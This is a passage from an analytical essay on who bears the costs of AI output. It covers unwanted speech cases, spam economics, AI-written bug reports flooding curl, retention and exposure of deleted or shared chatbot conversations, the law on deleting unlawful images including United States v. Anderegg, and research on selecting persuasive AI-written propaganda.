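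The Court reached a different result in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978). One afternoon in 1973, a New York radio station broadcast a monologue by the comedian George Carlin about words nobody could say on the air. A man who heard it while driving with his young son complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting. The station argued, among other things, that offended listeners could turn the radio off. Justice Stevens replied that this was like saying "the remedy for an assault is to run away after the first blow". The Court upheld the FCC's power to penalize the station, again by five votes to four.

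The station had broadcast a warning just before the monologue. Stevens thought warnings couldn't fully protect listeners, because people tune in at any moment and may miss them. The participants in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment did get a warning, but it didn't help.

The judges in both cases accepted that people are first exposed before they can react. Harlan was writing about "further" offence, and a person in the courthouse had to read the jacket to know not to look at it. The judges disagreed about whether that first moment was serious enough to justify restricting speech. In his dissent in *Pacifica*, Justice Brennan argued that a listener's brief discomfort before reaching the switch was worth accepting so that willing listeners could hear the programme.

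The setting also mattered. Cohen wore his jacket in a public building, where people expect to meet opinions they dislike. Radio reaches people at home and is easy for children to hear, and the Court relied on both points in a deliberately narrow ruling. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court declined to treat the internet the same way, partly because users seldom came across indecent material there by accident.

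That reasoning fits a chatbot that answers an adult's question fairly well, since the adult chose to ask. It fits autocomplete less well, because the suggestions appear without a request while the person is trying to write something else. The accounts that posed as 13-year-olds on TikTok hadn't searched for anything. The three cases were all about how far the government may restrict speech, so none of them settles what a provider owes to someone injured by its output. But Brennan's trade-off is useful for thinking about AI output. Letting other adults read what they want is worth a second of disgust. The harm is greater if a single glance can change someone's opinion without their noticing, or if the person looking is a child.

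## Who pays for the sorting when output is sent to other people?

American courts have also applied the idea of looking away to junk mail. In 1967, the philosopher Corliss Lamont complained that New York State was selling car owners' names and addresses, which brought them unsolicited advertisements. A federal judge ruled against him, writing that the "short, though regular, journey from mail box to trash can" was an acceptable burden under the Constitution. The Supreme Court quoted that line in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp* (1983), when it ruled that the government couldn't stop a manufacturer from mailing unsolicited advertisements for contraceptives, which people could throw away if they disliked them.

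Recipients can also stop future mail from a sender. Under a law the Court upheld in *Rowan v. Post Office Dept* (1970), anyone who found an advertisement sexually provocative could ask the Post Office to order the sender to stop writing to them and delete their name from its mailing lists. Nobody could overrule the recipient's opinion of what was provocative, so people could use the law against almost any advertiser.

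Under these rulings, a person has to throw away some unwanted letters but can refuse more from the same sender. This burden is light as long as every sender has an address and pays postage.

### Why email was different

A company that posts leaflets pays for each one, so it has a reason to skip people who are unlikely to buy. An email costs its sender almost nothing, while email providers pay to carry and store it and recipients spend time sorting it.

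Computer scientists showed how few buyers a spammer needs by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Schneier on Security's *The Economics of Spam* quotes their results. Almost 350 million messages sent over 26 days led to 28 sales averaging nearly $100 each, or about one sale for every 12 million messages. At 50 cents a letter, sending the messages by post would have cost about $6 million per sale.

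People still argued that recipients could deal with spam themselves. In a 2003 debate published by Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, the marketing professor Peter Fader said people already had a solution: "It's called the delete key." He got 40 to 50 spam messages a day and doubted that others minded them much more than he did. His colleague David Croson replied, in effect, that spam burdens the recipient far more than the sender, whereas junk letters and sales calls burden both.

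The Coalition Against Unsolicited Commercial Email (CAUCE) compared pressing delete to hanging up on a collect call after being forced to accept the charges. Deleting a message doesn't recover the money spent carrying it or the time spent recognizing it. In the formula, the recipient bears the checking cost c for every message, while the sender, who bears none of it, chooses the number of messages, N.

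### How much does spam cost?

Reiley and Rao (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that society loses about $100 for every dollar spammers make. Spammers don't pay for these losses, which economists call an externality. By the ratio of losses to gains, spam is about three times as wasteful as car theft and at least 100 times as wasteful as pollution from cars.

The published article estimates that spam costs American companies and consumers about $20 billion a year. That covers the time people spend on spam, the legitimate messages they miss, the extra servers and the anti-spam services. It estimates that spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million a year worldwide.

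The revenue estimate relies on infiltrations like that of Storm. The messages in that study would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $105 a day. The computer scientists thought they had seen about 1.5% of the network, so the whole campaign would have made roughly $7,000 a day, or $2.6 million a year. Adding up many such campaigns requires guessing how many there are and how similar they are.

The cost estimate is easier to dispute, because it depends on how long people take to deal with a message and what their time is worth. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a British campaign that might have welcomed a high figure, listed the study among recent "junk research".

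A rough calculation suggests that the ratio is believable. Times Higher Education's *Dealing with spam emails ‘costs academia more than peer review’* describes a study of spam sent to academics that assumed each message takes five seconds to delete. If an hour is worth $25, each deletion costs about 3.5 cents. About 82 million of the Storm messages got past the first line of blocking. If only one in ten of those reached a person, deleting them cost about $285,000, or 104 times what the messages earned. Halving either the time or the wage would still leave a ratio of about 50 to 1.

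The published comparison also sets American costs against worldwide revenue. Including the rest of the world's costs would make the ratio higher.

### What got rid of most spam?

In 2003, the most popular way to deal with spam was to click "delete" (Pew Research Center, 2003). By 2012, spammers were sending about 100 billion messages a day. Deleting all of them by hand, at five seconds each, would have taken about 17 million people working eight hours a day.

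Mail providers did nearly all of that work instead. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam*, a summary of Reiley and Rao's article by the managing editor of the journal that published it, says providers screened out the overwhelming majority of spam before it even reached a junk folder. Lists of known spam sources stopped about three-quarters of the Storm messages.

Individual decisions still helped, because providers pooled them. When many people marked a message as spam, the filter learned to look for its wording and links in other messages, so one person's click could spare thousands of others from sorting similar spam. Spammers then tried to corrupt the votes. In four months of data from Yahoo's mail service in 2009, 63% of the "not spam" votes came from accounts that had never marked anything as spam.

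Providers and courts also went after the senders. In 2011, people or programs opened 2.5 million Yahoo accounts each day, and Yahoo shut down half of them immediately or within a week. In March of that year, Microsoft and several partners used American and Dutch court orders to seize the computers controlling Rustock, a network that could send 30 billion messages a day. Worldwide spam fell by about a third at the same time.

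Laws about consent did less against such senders. The American CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets companies send commercial email until the recipient opts out, much as the law in *Rowan* did for letters. European rules from 2002 generally require consent first. Both laws work on companies that care about their reputation, but a spammer hiding behind a million hijacked computers can ignore them, and a recipient who replies to opt out may only confirm that someone reads the address.

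Spam filters also caught good messages. Pew found that 23% of email users worried that filters might block the messages they sent. A research firm estimated that such mistakes cost businesses $3.5 billion, mostly in time spent looking for lost messages. Techdirt's *What's The Cost Of Spam False Positives?* (2003) doubted the number and noted that it ignored what would happen to legitimate email without filters. Another firm estimated around the same time that spam cost businesses $10 billion. If both figures were right, the filters' mistakes cost about a third as much as the spam, and less than having no filters would have cost.

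### Text that the sender could have checked

A spammer knows the message is junk, but someone who sends an AI-written report or memo may think it is useful, and could find out whether it is by reading it. The sender is the user, who could discard the output but doesn't. The recipients are third parties, who have to check it even though the sender could often prevent the problem with the least effort.

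Suppose an AI tool takes 30 seconds to write a report of a security flaw in a free program. A maintainer, one of the often unpaid people who look after the program, needs 30 minutes to find out whether the flaw is real. The project pays $500 for each real flaw. Someone sends 100 such reports, four of which are correct. If the sender first spent ten minutes checking each report, they could discard 72 of the 96 wrong ones and send only the remaining 28, including the four correct ones.

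| Invented example | Sender checks nothing | Sender checks every report |
|---|---|---|
| Reports sent | 100 | 28 |
| Sender's time | 50 minutes | 17.5 hours |
| Maintainers' time | 50 hours | 14 hours |
| Sender's reward | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Checking takes the sender less than 17 hours and saves the maintainers 36 hours. But the sender earns $2,000 either way, so anyone motivated by the money will skip the checking.

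### From false reports to too many true ones

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, estimates that up to 30 billion copies are in use. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a conference in early 2026 where Stenberg said that about one in six security reports used to identify a real flaw, but that the share had fallen to one in 20 or 30 as people sent in AI output without checking it. The project had been paying $500 to $10,000 per flaw.

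One report from May 2025 included sample code and a log of the supposed crash. The log was fake, and the function named as the cause didn't exist in curl. The sender could have found that out in seconds by searching the code for the function's name. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

In September 2025, curl was getting three or four security reports a week. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing one took from hours to several days and usually involved several of the seven people on the security team. Someone had to read even the false reports, though the team dismissed most of them quickly.

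*High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, says that junk reports had stopped being a problem by April 2026. Almost every report now involved AI, and most were very good. In an informal poll, developers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and more than 20 other projects told him they saw the same trend. That suggests the tools improved, and that curl's decision to stop paying rewards in February was not the main cause.

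| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI reports | Not stated | About 17% |
| Late 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | About 3% to 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than 1 a day | 15% to 16% |
| Part of October 2026 | About 10 a day | Not stated |

From late 2025 to spring 2026, the number of reports roughly doubled, but the number of real flaws in them rose six- to ninefold. That is good for curl's users, but it gave the maintainers more work, because they have to fix and publicly announce a real flaw as well as assess it. In May, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Stenberg as saying that he was working more than ever and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours. A year earlier, when most reports were false, Stenberg had banned the people who sent the false ones and compared the flood to an attack meant to knock a website offline.

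People often tell Stenberg to ignore anything written by AI. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) replies that this "cannot be done" because the reports describe real problems, and ignoring them would leave curl's users vulnerable. Deleting security reports unread is riskier than deleting spam, which almost never hurts anyone, because the loss of a correct report can hurt people who have never heard of it.

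A scanning service run by Anthropic, the AI company, shows how difficult the sorting has become. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher using the service reported one of the worst flaws in curl for years, which could in rare conditions let an attacker run code on someone's computer. The project then signed up for regular scans. On November 5, an automated email arrived with 45 claimed security flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the team's verdicts:

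- five were security flaws, all of low severity
- 36 were ordinary bugs
- three weren't bugs at all
- one had the problem backwards, and its proposed repair would have created the flaw it warned about

Of the 45 findings, 41 identified a real problem, but only five correctly identified a security flaw. A filter that threw out all such reports would have spared the team weeks of work in November, but it would also have thrown out the report of the serious flaw in September. Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial. Anthropic is a single, known sender and curl asked for the scans, so curl can easily refuse more of them, much as the householders in *Rowan* could refuse more letters.

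### How curl limits what it receives

Most of curl's reports come from strangers, who are harder to stop. Stenberg first asked reporters whether they had used AI. Three or four people admitted it, and after that nobody did. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

Some measures didn't depend on knowing who had used AI. The maintainers took no security reports in July 2026. According to daniel.haxx.se, they felt relieved within days and went back to features they had been neglecting. One person emailed a report to Stenberg anyway, and he ignored it. He didn't know afterwards whether attackers had benefited from the break, but he said he would be surprised if they had. The high volume of reports returned, and in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg wrote that he had spent most of the week sorting about ten new reports a day.

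Since October 26, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that more than 90% of reports in recent years fell below high severity. The change doesn't reduce the work per report, but it may spread it among more people. Stenberg admits that it also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. The flood of reports has therefore led to slightly more risk for curl's users.

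The curl project also tries to make each report easier to read. Its disclosure policy asks people to explain the problem briefly in their own words and not to paste in long AI-generated text. Someone who can't do that probably hasn't understood the flaw, so the rule makes senders do some checking. AI can help too, since Stenberg says that reports now often include a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be hard to write and now takes "just a prompt or two".

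A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested a $10 fee for each report, with a $20 reward if the bug turned out to be real. Croson had proposed something similar for email in 2003, letting people charge strangers for their attention. A fee would make mass reporting expensive, but a reporter would have to be right more than half the time to come out ahead. Most people who reported security flaws to curl before AI would have lost money if only confirmed flaws earned the reward. They might have come out ahead if ordinary bugs counted too, but the fee would still deter a student who had one good finding but no credit card.

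### Documents passed between colleagues

Offices have a milder version of the problem. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, published a survey of 1,150 American employees in *Harvard Business Review*. They asked about "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. About 40% said that they had received some in the previous month and that each case took nearly two hours to deal with. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee.

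These figures probably overstate the harm done by AI. Employees had to guess whether a colleague had used it, people tend to remember the most annoying cases, and the survey didn't compare AI-generated documents with bad ones written without AI. People also sent their colleagues useless ten-page memos before chatbots, but writing one took an afternoon, which limited how many they sent.

The number of recipients matters as much as the quality. Suppose someone generates a six-page memo in 30 seconds and sends it to eight colleagues, who each spend ten minutes working out what it means, for a total of 80 minutes. If the sender first spends 15 minutes cutting it to a page that takes two minutes to read, the total falls to 31 minutes, including the sender's time.

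An employee can't block their manager the way a householder could block an advertiser. But coworkers have to keep working together, so a person who sends careless documents loses some of their colleagues' trust. About half of the people in the survey said they thought less of a colleague who had sent them workslop. Spammers and anonymous bug reporters don't face that penalty. Employers could increase it by holding the sender responsible for everything in a document, however it was written.

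### Submissions to journals, funders and code repositories

Editors and reviewers have the same problem as curl's maintainers, because a plausible paper takes far less time to generate than to judge. By late 2025, arXiv, a repository where scientists post papers before peer review, was receiving hundreds of computer science review articles a month. Its moderators said many were little more than annotated lists of references. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them.

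That rule protects arXiv's volunteers by passing the sorting to peer reviewers, who also face a large volume of submissions. Some reviewers seem to be passing it on to chatbots. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI text, estimated that AI had written about 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Detectors make mistakes, and a reviewer may have read a paper carefully before asking a chatbot to write the review. But if the reviewer didn't read the paper, its author may get a rejection or acceptance that no person has thought about.

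Other organizations limit how much each person can send. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, received more than 40 applications from one scientist in one round, and said that AI tools might have made such numbers possible. Since September 2025, it has accepted no more than six applications a year from any lead scientist. In October 2026, after a steep rise in code changes written partly by AI, curl limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI.

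With a limit like this, the organization doesn't have to ask who used AI, a question curl's reporters soon stopped answering honestly. The limit also gives senders a reason to choose what they send, because a scientist allowed six applications a year will want to send the best six. It works only where the organization can tell people apart. The health institutes know their applicants by name and employer, but a code repository may know only a username, and anyone refused under one username can return under another.

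## Is discarded output really gone?

Clicking "delete" removes a chatbot's answer from the user's screen, but other copies may survive. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to leave a violent husband, gets a poor answer and deletes the chat. The provider's servers may hold it for several more weeks. If an automated system flagged it, another copy may be in a safety reviewer's queue. The provider may already have trained a model on it, and deleting the chat doesn't undo the training. The chatbot may also have saved a "memory", a note about her that it uses in later chats. When OpenAI introduced memories in 2024, it stored them separately, so deleting a chat didn't delete the memories saved from it. If she sent a friend a link to the chat, the friend may have saved the page. Her laptop may also have copies in a backup and in the browser's cache, which stores recently viewed pages so that they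 load faster.

The copy that matters most to her is probably one that the provider doesn't control, because her husband may well open the laptop but can't look at the provider's servers.

Code assistants also leave traces. GitHub kept records of dismissed suggestions, and in tests by Lyu and colleagues, the edit history brought back a password that had been removed with undo.

G includes harm from stored copies, but the formula counts G only for harmful outputs. A stored copy can hurt someone even if the output itself was fine. For example, if a violent husband finds advice his wife received about leaving him, good advice is as dangerous to her as bad advice.

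### How long do OpenAI and Anthropic keep deleted chats?

Both companies say that they erase most deleted chats within 30 days. These are the main periods in their policies, including OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*:

| Situation | How long the provider keeps the chat |
|---|---|
| User deletes a ChatGPT chat | Up to 30 days |
| User leaves a temporary ChatGPT chat without saving it | Up to 30 days |
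| Business uses OpenAI's "zero data retention" service | Not at all |
| User deletes a Claude chat | Up to 30 days |
| Business user has an "incognito" Claude chat | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic's safety system flags a business user's chat | Up to 2 years |

A temporary chat never appears in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep it for as long as it keeps a chat the user deleted. OpenAI says it does this for safety.

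OpenAI makes exceptions to deletion for security, legal duties and chats that it has "de-identified" by removing the link to the user. De-identified chats can still reveal who someone is. For example, a question about a rare illness in a small town may identify the patient without a name. Users can also misunderstand the controls. Archiving a ChatGPT conversation doesn't delete it, and a file saved to the user's library has to be deleted separately.

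Anthropic keeps data longest when it suspects misuse. For flagged chats on its business products, it also keeps the safety system's scores for up to seven years. In August 2025, it extended its retention period to five years for consumers who let it train on their chats, though it said it would not use deleted chats in future training.

Reporting a bad answer can cause it to be stored for longer than ignoring it would. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic kept data submitted with feedback or a bug report for ten years.

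### The order to keep deleted chats

In 2025, OpenAI had to suspend its deletion promise to most ChatGPT users under the exception for legal duties. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other news outlets brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work.

On May 13, 2025, Ona T. Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). In January, she had refused to make OpenAI keep everything and had asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so when she issued the May order.

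OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with most developers' use of OpenAI's models. The order didn't cover the versions for large companies and universities, or businesses with a zero-retention agreement.

OpenAI objected, but Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had been infringing copyright. That is plausible, but people also delete chats about private matters, such as a rash, and the order required OpenAI to keep those too.

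OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025. Under the agreement described in MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), it must still preserve what it held before that date, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI said in October that the preserved data was a limited set from April to September, and that only a small legal and security team could open it. The set presumably starts in April because chats deleted then were still within their 30-day retention period when the order came.

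The outlets also fought to read users' chats. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, rejecting OpenAI's privacy objection, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out deleted and temporary chats. Deleting a chat early therefore kept it from the outlets' lawyers.

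OpenAI's first version of the sample contained 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called it unusable, and OpenAI produced a less redacted version in January. In March, she ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July 2026, the outlets, filing together as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked for sanctions against OpenAI. They allege that it kept deleting chats despite the order and had to replace about a million conversations in the sample because the originals were gone. OpenAI responded in August that the outlets were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). If the outlets are right, OpenAI breached a court order by deleting some chats that users had asked it to delete. Someone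 who deleted a chat that summer can't tell from the public filings whether a copy still exists.

The outlets also allege that OpenAI told the court it couldn't search its logs for their articles when it could. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had no way to preserve only the conversations that mentioned the outlets' work. If it did have a way to do this, a much narrower order might have been enough, and most of the chats that users deleted could have been erased on schedule.

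The order mainly harmed people who had confided in ChatGPT trusting OpenAI's promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days. They lost control over those chats even though they weren't part of the lawsuit. Keeping the chats also created a risk that hackers would steal them, which deletion would have prevented.

### When shared chats turned up on Google

Few people could open the chats that OpenAI kept for the court, but in the summer of 2025 anyone with a search engine could read some of the chats that users had shared.

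People typically use ChatGPT's share button to send a friend or colleague a public link to a conversation. The sharing window also had an option to let search engines find the page. Fast Company found nearly 4,500 such conversations in Google's results, according to The Washington Times (2025). Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* says some of them discussed mental health problems and relationships.

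OpenAI removed the option on July 31. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it a "short-lived experiment" that gave people too many chances to share things by accident. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*, treats the episode as evidence that privacy settings are hard to design. Many of the users who chose the option apparently hadn't understood what it did.

The known harm was the exposure of private details. Someone could have lost a job or a relationship if an employer or partner recognized them, though the reports don't describe such a case. The figure of 4,500 is incomplete because it covers only what one search found. OpenAI said it was working to remove the pages from search results, according to Search Engine Land, but this couldn't delete copies that strangers had already saved.

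Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, used the incident to promote Grok as an alternative. Three weeks later, Grok's shared chats turned out to be on Google too, and Forbes counted more than 370,000 of them. Fortune (2025) reports that Grok's share button, unlike ChatGPT's, gave no warning that the chats could become public. Meta's AI app published shared chats in an in-app feed, and many users didn't realize this.

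A provider can keep shared chats out of the main search engines with one line of code. Users could also keep them out by never pressing "share", but people have good reasons to show a chat to a friend, so the provider is clearly better placed to prevent this exposure. Users who want strangers to find a conversation can still post it somewhere public.

### Does it help to delete an unlawful image quickly?

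A private chat is usually lawful to keep, but possessing an image of child sexual abuse can itself be a crime. American and English law both give some protection to a person who gets rid of such an image quickly.

The American defence is in 18 U.S.C. 2252A(d). It applies to someone who possessed fewer than three images and who, promptly and in good faith, did one of two things:

- took reasonable steps to destroy each image
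- reported the matter to a law enforcement agency and gave it access to each image

The person must not have kept a copy or let anyone except law enforcement see one. This is an affirmative defence, so the defendant has to raise and prove it. It applies to charges of possessing the images, but not to charges of making, receiving or distributing them. A separate law on obscene images of children, 18 U.S.C. 1466A, includes much the same defence and also covers drawings and computer-made pictures of children who don't exist.

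The two-image limit suits a stray email attachment better than an image generator, which may return four pictures for one prompt. If all four were unlawful, the user could not use the defence, however fast they deleted them. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the user knowingly possessed the pictures, so someone who asked for something innocent and deleted the result at once might not need the defence.

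In England and Wales, section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 protects a person who received an indecent photograph of a child without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. The Act also covers computer-made images that look like photographs, and a 2009 law has a similar defence for other prohibited images of children, such as drawings. Neither law limits the number of images or defines an unreasonable time.

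Parliament had unwanted messages in mind, and the defence requires that someone sent the image "without any prior request". If a person asks a generator for a family at the beach and gets an indecent picture of a child, they requested a picture but not the one they got, and it is unclear from the wording whether that counts as a request.

Promptly deleting a child sexual abuse image can give a user a legal defence, but it doesn't oblige the provider to delete anything. If the provider reports the image to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, US federal law requires it to preserve the contents of the report as evidence for a year.

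### When is a deleted file still possessed?

Deleting a file usually doesn't erase its data. The computer marks the space as free, and the data remain until something else overwrites them, which may take months. Police can often recover the file with special software, so courts have had to decide whether someone who deleted a file still possesses it.

Courts deciding whether someone possesses a deleted file have mostly asked whether the person knew about it and could still get at it. In *R v Porter* (2006), the Court of Appeal in London considered images that a man had deleted from his computer, including from its recycle bin. It ruled that a person doesn't possess an image he can no longer retrieve. Someone with the skill and software to recover it might still possess it, so the same deleted file could be lawful on one person's computer and unlawful on another's.

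In *United States v. Flyer* (2011), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned a possession conviction for similar reasons. The government had no evidence that the man knew the deleted files were still on his computer or that he had the software to see them. But a prosecutor who can prove that someone knowingly had an image before deleting it can still charge them for that earlier possession, which is why the defences for prompt destruction matter.

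Cached files make knowledge a harder question, because the browser saves them automatically. The Ninth Circuit decided two child pornography cases on this point in 2006. In *United States v. Kuchinski*, it refused to count thousands of cached images against a man because nothing showed that he knew about the cache or could control the files in it. In *United States v. Romm*, it upheld the conviction of a man who knew that his browser saved the images and who had looked at them before deleting them. Congress has since made it a crime to access child pornography with intent to view it, so prosecutors no longer have to prove that the viewer possessed the cached copy.

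These rulings protect a user whose browser stored an unwanted image without their noticing, but they offer much less protection to someone who searched for the image and later deleted it.

### United States v. Anderegg

Courts are deciding whether people may keep AI-generated images of this kind at home. According to the government, Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of children, and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of children and with transferring them to someone under 16.

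The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. On August 25, 2026, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, the Seventh Circuit, agreed. Judge Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, explained that three Supreme Court decisions set the boundaries:

- *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) gives people a right to possess obscene material in their own homes.
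- *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) lets states ban possession of sexual images of real children, even at home.
- *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) rejected arguments for banning images made without real children that were much like the government's arguments in this case.

The government conceded that the images in the charges didn't depict a real child and that nobody could link them to one, so the case fell under *Stanley* rather than *Osborne*. A court could rule differently on an image made from a photograph of a real child.

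Lee wrote that the judges had "some concerns" about these lines because the Supreme Court drew them before software could make images nearly indistinguishable from photographs. Lee added that only the Supreme Court could change them. A concurring judge also asked the Court for guidance, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026). In November, *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) called on the Court to clarify the law. For now, the possession charge is dismissed and the other three stand.

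The ruling covers only private possession on the facts of one case, and making or sending the images can still be a crime. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected a free-speech argument from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images of children. It reasoned that the Constitution doesn't protect obscenity, whether or not the children are real. The two rulings don't directly conflict, because receiving an image is a different offence from having it at home.

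Deleting the images would have made little legal difference for someone in Anderegg's position. The court held that the government can't punish him for keeping them at home, and deleting them wouldn't have been a defense to the charge of making them.

### Why keep records at all?

Surviving copies can also help people an output has hurt. Investigators found Anderegg because Meta, which owns Instagram, reported a message in October 2023. In the message history, he allegedly explained to the minor how he had made the images. Stable Diffusion was running on his laptop, so no AI company had logs of his prompts. If Instagram had kept nothing, the police would have had much less evidence.

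Records can also settle disputes about a provider's conduct. OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam Raine to seek help has little value unless someone can check it against the conversations. His parents need the same conversations to show what else ChatGPT told him.

Logs also make ordinary defects easier to trace. Suppose the online shop from earlier discovers after three months that its refund code is broken. If the developer deleted the chat that produced the code, the provider has probably erased it too and can't easily find out whether other customers got the same faulty function. The News Plaintiffs quote an OpenAI lawyer telling the court that the 30-day delay exists "so that we can go back", but it helps only with faults that are found quickly.

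Keeping everything for years would solve this, but it would expose every user to investigate a few. Keeping only suspicious chats for longer, as Anthropic does, exposes far fewer people. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million chats involve serious misuse, and a safety system flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. The provider then keeps 10,890 chats, about 1% of the total, including 900 of the 1,000 that investigators might need. But the other 9,990 are harmless, and many may be about sex, drugs or suicide, because the system looks for those subjects. The people who wrote them have the most to lose from a leak, so the provider should limit who can read flagged chats and quickly delete those that a reviewer clears.

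A safety system won't flag a broken refund function, and it may miss an answer that only later turns out to be dangerous. For those cases, it makes more sense to preserve the output of particular accounts once a dispute begins. The news outlets and OpenAI eventually agreed to something similar for new chats. OpenAI kept saving the output of certain named accounts but let everyone else's deletions go ahead. Preservation can't recover anything erased before the dispute, so a user who suspects that an answer has caused harm should save a copy before deleting the chat.

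## What if the user wants the harmful output?

Someone who sets out to deceive people will publish the most convincing draft and delete the rest. Discarding then makes the harm worse, because the published text is more deceptive than a typical draft.

Suppose 5% of a model's drafts on some topic would deceive a typical reader. A propagandist who publishes the first draft has a 5% chance of publishing one that works, but the chance of getting at least one that works rises to 64% with 20 drafts (1 − 0.95^20) and 90% with 45.

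| Share of drafts that would deceive | Chance that one of 20 works | Drafts needed for a 64% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 20 |
| 2.5% | 40% | About 40 |
| 0.5% | 10% | About 205 |

If a provider halves the share of harmful drafts, it halves the harm from careless users, but a determined user will keep generating drafts until one is harmful. The provider may do better to limit that user's attempts or close the account.

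The table assumes that each draft succeeds or fails independently. Copilot's wrong answers tended to cluster on the same problems, and a model's refusals may cluster too, so 20 requests for something it has learned to refuse may get 20 refusals. The propagandist also has to recognize which draft would deceive people, and that is harder than recognizing a typo.

### Does choosing the best draft make propaganda more persuasive?

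Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested this with GPT-3, now a very old model. They took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating its main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects to show the style. GPT-3 then wrote three new articles on that topic.

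In December 2021, 8,221 American adults rated how much they agreed with the main points of four of the six articles without reading anything on those topics. They then read an article on each of the other two topics and rated those points. One point was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
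| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| Any GPT-3 article | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

A person read the first set of 18 GPT-3 articles and discarded two that didn't make the intended claim. That small amount of work added about two points, and the gap between GPT-3 and the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant.

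Choosing the best of three seems to have added another six points to the edited-prompt articles, but some of that was luck. Goldstein and colleagues picked the "best" articles using the same survey answers they used to measure persuasion, and one of three equally good articles will always score highest by chance. If readers were spread evenly over the original and GPT-3 articles, each article had about 390 readers, and luck alone would add about two points. A real propagandist would also have to guess which article was best or pay to test them.

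Unselected GPT-3 articles already had more than four-fifths of the effect of the original propaganda. Selecting the best drafts matters most when good drafts are rare, and good drafts are becoming more common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews many experiments and concludes that larger models are more persuasive and that AI can match human experts at writing persuasive text. In one study it cites, people changed their beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI and by nine after talking to another person.

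These results come from experiments that usually measured opinions soon after a single article or conversation. Outside the laboratory, volume may matter as much as quality. *Generative propaganda* studied a website in a state-backed disinformation campaign and found that AI tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

The readers of propaganda are third parties, and telling them where it came from may not protect them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues found that labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, February 2026). Warnings about a biased writing assistant were similarly ineffective.

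### What people asked Grok to do

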